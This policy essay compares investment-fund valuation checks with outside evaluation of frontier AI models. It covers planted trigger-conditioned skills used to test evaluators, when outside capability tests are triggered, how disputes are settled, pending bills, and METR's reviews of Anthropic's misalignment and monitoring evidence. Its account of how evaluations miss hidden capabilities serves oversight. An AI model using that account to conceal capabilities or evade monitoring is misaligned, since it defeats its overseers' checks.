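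Incident records are poor evidence that a capability is absent, even when a company searches carefully. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on July 30. In August, while preparing files for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but it may also have missed incidents, since the first search must have seemed thorough too.

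It was also partly luck that Anthropic found the fourth incident, because it was collecting material for an outsider at the time. That is a small argument for outside evaluators, who may be useful simply because the company has to organize its files for them.

### Planted capabilities

Testers could also create cases with a known answer. A developer, or preferably a third party, could train a copy of a model to have a harmless but unusual skill, such as decoding an invented cipher, that appears only under certain conditions. Evaluators would then look for hidden skills without knowing what had been added. Some copies should have no added skill, to catch evaluators who always report finding one.

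Planted skills would test the evaluators, and could do so before a model's release, whereas a market sale tests the valuation of one asset. If a team found only 3 of 10 planted skills, its failure to find a dangerous skill in the real model would be weak evidence that the model lacked one. If it found 8, the result would be encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%.

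The main difficulty is that a planted skill may be easier to find than one that developed naturally. A crude hidden trigger might leave traces that a natural skill wouldn't, and a team that practiced on planted skills could become expert at finding only those. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a team is good. The method is still worth using, especially if the people who plant the skills keep changing how they do it, because a low score would be strong evidence that a team isn't good.

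### Private assets that go years without a sale

A fund manager could object that the difference between funds and AI is smaller than it looks. A fund might hold a stake in a private company for eight years, during which investors may enter and leave at prices based on the manager's estimates, with no sale to correct them. The eventual sale price is little help in judging whether the mark from six years earlier was accurate, because the company has changed.

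The comparison between fund valuation and AI testing partly holds, because in the years before a sale a fund has to rely on the kinds of evidence available to AI testers. IOSCO's draft suggests checking one valuation method against a second, testing how much a result moves when the assumptions change, and having someone who didn't build a model review it. AI evaluators could use all three checks without a market price.

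But the private stake still provides more information than an AI model does. The company reports its profits, may sell new shares to outsiders, and has competitors with known values. With a private loan, the lender can see whether the borrower pays the interest. A fund that sells many such assets over the years can also learn whether its marks tend to be too high, even if it can't check every one.

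A longer wait also doesn't change how much harm a mistake can do. A fund that pays $100 million for a stake in a private company normally can't lose more than that on it, however wrong its marks were, but the harm from an AI model has no similar limit.

A fund that sells a tenth of its stake in a private asset to an outside buyer gets a real price to check its mark on the rest. A developer can do something similar by first releasing a model to a limited group of outsiders. Anthropic did this when it initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that wanted to fix their own software, and Epoch AI used their reports as part of its evidence two months later. A limited release won't reveal everything a hostile user could do, since the first users have good intentions and probably won't try. But it lets the developer learn from people outside the company while the model is still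 fairly easy to withdraw.

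## When an outside test should be required and how disagreements are settled

Few groups can test a frontier model well, so outsiders can't test every claim a developer makes. Funds have the same problem with valuation experts. AIMA's guide reserves them mainly for positions that are large, that only the manager can price, or that no expert has looked at for a year. Each of these triggers has a rough equivalent for AI:

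| A fund should call in an expert when | A developer would need an outside test when |
|---|---|
| A position is large | The model is close to a capability threshold, or the harm would be very severe |
| The fund relies on the manager's figure | The only evidence comes from the developer's own tests |
| Twelve months have passed | There is a major new model or a better way to elicit its abilities |

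### Closeness to a threshold and severity of harm

A fund can compare a position with its NAV because both are in dollars. Dangerous capabilities have no common unit, but where a developer has expressed a threshold as a test score, the rule could be to require an outside test when:

developer's best score + allowance ≥ threshold

The allowance covers what the developer's testers probably missed, and should be larger when the harm would be worse. Suppose the threshold is 50% for each of these sets of tasks:

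| Capability | Developer's best score | Allowance | Total | Outside test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into small firms' networks | 30% | 12 points | 42% | No |
| Breaking into well-defended networks | 42% | 12 points | 54% | Yes |
| Helping a beginner make a known pathogen | 30% | 25 points | 55% | Yes |

The 12 points could come from retests of the developer's earlier models. The 25 points are a judgment about how much worse an epidemic would be than a break-in, and nobody has good data for setting that number.

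The main weakness of this rule is that the developer's own score decides whether an outsider checks its work. If its testers stop at 37% on the well-defended networks instead of 42%, the total is 49% and no outside test is required. A fund can avoid a similar problem by using the highest mark anyone has proposed, but a new model may have no other score. A regulator could therefore add triggers that don't depend on the developer's safety tests, such as a large jump in the model's scores on public coding benchmarks, where the developer wants to do well. It could also require outside tests for a random sample of the remaining claims.

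Developers also write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has sections on updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can have good reasons, but if the developer in the table raised its threshold for well-defended networks to 60%, it would no longer need the outside test. It would be safer to keep using the old threshold to decide whether an outside test is required until an outsider has reviewed the change.

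A developer may not need an outside capability test if it admits that its model has crossed a threshold and adds the safeguards it promised. The testers would do more good by trying to get around those safeguards, unless the model might be close to the next threshold.

### Claims that rest on the developer's tests alone

It makes sense to require an outside test when a claim rests on the developer's work alone and concerns a capability near a threshold. For other claims, an outsider could review the developer's evidence. Requiring an outside test wherever the developer's tests were the only evidence would cover most of what developers publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and found that 68%, or about 353, were internal. The existing evaluators couldn't repeat all of these, and many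 concern abilities that are nowhere near dangerous.

The rule also needs to define an outside test. A developer's own study wouldn't count, even if an outside virologist helped with it. A harder case is an outside team that runs the developer's tasks on the developer's software. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues, who set out nine criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation, note that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it can be blurred. A team running the developer's tasks would catch a misreported score but might not notice that the tasks were the wrong ones. For claims near a threshold, outsiders should therefore choose at least some of the tasks.

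### New models and better elicitation

Yearly tests are too infrequent for AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an annual test in August would have missed both.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an outside team might report that a particular version of a model can't complete a type of attack with $10,000 of computing time. The finding would lapse if the developer trained the model further, or if much better software tools became available for attempting the attack.

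Better tools can make a model more dangerous in practice even when the model itself hasn't changed. For example, a new program for running AI agents might raise an old model's score on a dangerous-capability test from 35% to 48%. Similarly, a loan can lose value when interest rates rise, even though the borrower hasn't changed.

If only "major" models need an outside test, developers could avoid one by releasing many small updates. Five updates that each add 4 percentage points raise a model's test score by 20 points, even though none looks major on its own. The rule should be based on the total change since the last outside test. The developer could run quick automated tests on every version and bring in outside testers when the total passes, say, 10 points.

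In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They also list the option of unannounced visits at times the evaluator chooses. Surprise visits would suit checks of security and monitoring better than uplift trials, which need weeks of preparation. But an evaluator could ask without warning for the latest internal model and run a few quick tests on it. That would help show whether the developer was putting off a full test by calling its newest model unfinished.

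### What a tolerance would mean

A formal dispute should begin when the developer's result and the outside team's result fall on different sides of a threshold, however small the gap. In a fund, two prices that differ by less than the tolerance need no explanation, but a flat tolerance of 5 percentage points would work badly for AI. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, scores of 48% and 52% are within that tolerance, yet the difference determines whether the model needs those safeguards. Scores of 10% and 25% are 15 points apart, but both are below the threshold, so the gap doesn't change which safeguards the model needs.

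Chance also produces gaps between teams' results. Suppose two equally good teams test the same model on separate sets of 50 tasks, and its true success rate is 45%. Their results will differ by more than 5 points about 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time with 1,000 tasks each. A policy that ignored the number of tasks would start many disputes over differences caused by chance.

If an outside test produces a higher score than the developer's and the result holds up when checked, it should replace the developer's score, for the same reason that results shouldn't be averaged. A lower outside score may only mean that the outside testers lacked time, tools or the right version of the model.

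Some disagreements have no numbers to compare. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. She explains that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and that companies don't make standardized claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove. This is a good argument against inventing a numerical tolerance for such judgments. The evaluator and the developer can still agree in advance on what counts as a disagreement, for instance that the evaluator thinks the model may have crossed a threshold and the developer thinks it hasn't.

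### Overrides and who would rule on them

For an AI model, an override would mean setting aside an outside result that the policy would normally use. Suppose the developer measures 42%, below a threshold of 50%, an outside team measures 61%, and the developer objects that the model had already seen the answers to some tasks. The developer may be right but should have to prove it, as a manager does when challenging a vendor's price. It could identify the leaked tasks and ask another team to repeat the test with new tasks.

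The higher score should apply until the dispute is settled, because a developer can usually postpone a release or add restrictions, whereas a fund's board must pick a figure because investors are waiting to trade. This also gives the developer a reason to produce its evidence quickly. The policy should set a deadline, perhaps three weeks, to protect the developer from a slow or stubborn evaluator.

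Several bodies could make the ruling. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, particularly serious concerns would eventually go to a government body. Starting with the company's own bodies is reasonable, but it has the same problem as sending a dispute with a fund's manager to a board the manager runs.

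An industry body might be more independent. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a standards body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers. Such a body could hire experts and see evidence from several developers. But any developer might be the next to ask for an override, so all of them would have some interest in lenient rulings.

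A government-appointed panel of technical experts would probably be best for settling disputes about results near a threshold. Because a government may want its country's companies to release models quickly, the panel should publish every override, with the reasons and any dissent. Repeated overrides should prompt a review, as in a fund.

### How existing rules and proposals compare

No law in force in December 2026 combines all these triggers. The table compares two existing sets of rules with the three main bills in the US Congress, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) summarized on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

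| Rule or bill | Status | Who checks the developer | When or what they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, for developers that sign it | Qualified independent evaluators | Models, as part of risk assessment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Compliance with the law, every year |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organizations | Under an evaluation regime set by a new regulator |
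| MONITOR Act | New bill | Independent verification organizations | Before release, which needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external use |

The EU code currently comes closest to requiring an outside capability test. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, signatories are to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Outside testing is the default under the code, whereas a fund brings in an expert only when something triggers it. Exceptions include a model at least as safe as one already assessed and a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator but couldn't find one. Because evaluators are scarce, developers could use the second exception quite often.

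**Illinois SB 315** requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Every year, an auditor must check whether they comply with the law, but the law doesn't require a test of the model. This is like checking that a fund followed its valuation policy without revaluing its assets. A developer could pass the audit even if it had badly underestimated what its model can do.

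The three federal bills would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR has the simplest way to settle disputes, because a developer couldn't release an advanced model without approval. SAFE goes furthest on testing and would also cover models that a company uses only internally. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in about July 2028, after several more generations of models.

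Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to block a dangerous release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That reverses the burden of proof in AIMA's guide, because the government, which has the least information about the model, would have to prove the developer wrong.

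Under the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By the end of January 2027, the companies are also to adopt standards for internal controls and set up independent committees to review their compliance with the accord. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" those controls should monitor. The accord therefore sets a deadline for hiring auditors without settling what would trigger a test.

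In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to make audits mandatory and independent. Making audits mandatory would matter most for the developers least willing to accept them.

### What the four assurance levels measure

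Brundage and colleagues instead ask how much confidence an audit should provide, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and would be the starting point for all frontier AI.
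- **AAL-2** adds more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

These levels describe confidence in a conclusion, while the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator can see. An evaluator with excellent access could still reach a weak conclusion by testing hastily.

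The levels are helpful in showing that no current audit can rule out something like the forged contract that Infinity Q's founder gave his auditor, since AAL-4 is out of reach. But they don't determine when a particular capability needs an outside test. The recommendation depends mainly on how advanced the developer is, so a developer slightly behind the leaders could face lighter checks on an equally dangerous biology model. The levels would work better alongside a trigger based on the capability and the possible harm.

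Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would deal with careless evaluators over time, but somebody else would still have to rule on a dispute about whether to release a model next week.

### Testing the model or assessing the developer's evidence

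All these triggers assume that outsiders should do some testing themselves. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research largely disagrees. In notes on LessWrong, he separates generating facts, such as by running a capability test, from analyzing evidence that already exists. He suspects that once AI becomes really dangerous, third parties should generate only a small part of the facts that matter, and the company should report the rest. He also doubts that one organization should do both jobs, because they need different skills.

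Developers tend to favor a similar division of work. In the Frontier Model Forum's description, internal teams first assess a model's capabilities and then assess the measures meant to contain them, and third parties support either stage. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls outside evaluations "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

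When the manager of a private loan is the best source for its value, the administrator checks the manager's evidence without building its own model of the borrower. One person can check many loans this way, and a small team of AI experts could similarly check far more claims than it could test.

Such a review can find faulty reasoning and missing evidence, but it can't easily find false statements. Random checks would help. If a developer's report contains 200 factual statements and 10 are wrong, an outsider who verifies 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. But random checks can't reveal a capability that the developer never found, because the report contains no statement about it. Undiscovered capabilities are the main worry when a model is near a threshold, so outsiders should test the model themselves in that case and rely on review otherwise.

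Buck also describes a dilemma that assessors face when a developer won't share evidence. If they give the developer a bad score for withholding it, insiders may dismiss the score as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the site less credible. But if assessors make their best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by saying nothing. One way out would be to leave the best guess unchanged and require an outside test whenever a developer refuses to share evidence.

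### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done several reviews of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic was expected to revise its report in response to the process, so METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the expected changes, and explained how the two differed. Administrators could usefully do the same, because a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell what the challenge changed.

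Anthropic's August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, was low as of July. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasons are more useful than a verdict of "low" alone, because the main one would no longer apply to a more capable model.

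The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

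METR got much more access for its next assessment, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

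Anthropic had a plausible reason for these redactions, and the table shows readers where they have to trust METR. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. When evidence must stay confidential, a second evaluator should also see it and publish its own conclusion.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A tolerance applied only to the overall verdicts would not have flagged this disagreement, since both verdicts were "low". The disagreement is now public, but no outside body has the job of settling it.

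### What developers do with outside findings

A fund's vendor has to answer a price challenge, but AI developers often give no public answer when an outsider finds a problem. The Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026 and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

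| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without an adequate public response | 154 (86%) |

To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific and proportionate fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the fix publicly and credit the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings got an adequate response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

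The 86% figure may include problems that developers fixed, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies may have good security reasons for saying little about a weakness. But even if developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, the other 77, or 43% of the 179, would still be unfixed, and outsiders would have no way to find out which ones.

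Requiring the developer to answer a finding publicly would improve the process with little extra work. The developer would have a set time to accept the finding and describe its fix, dispute it and give reasons, or ask for longer to investigate. If publishing the details would help attackers, the developer could send those details to the evaluator and a regulator and publish only which answer it gave. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for embedded assessments. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, the developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt, and the evaluator would keep reporting any that the developer hadn't dealt with.

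### Transparency reports for AI models

Some fund administrators send investors a transparency report, which shows how much of the fund's NAV is based on independent prices and how much on the manager's. It may also show how much of the portfolio the administrator has confirmed with banks and other outside parties. In the earlier example of a fund with $190 million of other net assets and a disputed swap, suppose independent sources price everything else and the board accepts the manager's mark of $12.0 million. The report would show 94.1% of NAV as independently priced and 5.9% as priced by the manager. Investors could see how much of the NAV would be in doubt if the manager's mark were wrong, but they couldn't tell from the report whether it was.

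A developer could publish the same kind of summary. Suppose a report on a new model makes twelve claims about what the model can and can't do:

| How the claim was checked | Claims | Share | Claims near a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests alone | 5 | 42% | 2 |
| Outsiders reviewed the developer's evidence | 4 | 33% | 1 |
| Outsiders tested the model | 3 | 25% | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **100%** | **3** |

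The developer could truthfully say that outsiders had examined seven of the twelve claims, or 58%. But only 25% had an outside test, and none of those were near a threshold. Under the triggers described above, all three claims in the last column would need an outside test.

Percentages are less meaningful here than in a fund, because claims have no dollar value. A developer could split its three outside-tested claims into six narrower ones and raise the share from 25% (3 out of 12) to 40% (6 out of 15) without more testing. Listing the claims near a threshold separately makes such splitting less useful. A regulator could also set the list of claims in advance, so that readers could compare developers.

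A label such as "independently priced" also has to be accurate. Infinity Q's swaps would have qualified for it because the figures came from an outside service, even though the manager had altered the models. An AI transparency report should therefore state who chose the tasks, which version of the model the outside testers had, what access the developer refused them, and whether it redacted anything important to their conclusions. If the developer and the outside testers got different results, the report should give both.

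California already requires a small part of this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, makes large developers state how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer could meet that requirement with a sentence naming the groups that took part, and readers would not know whether those groups had lent the developer a virologist or run a full independent test.
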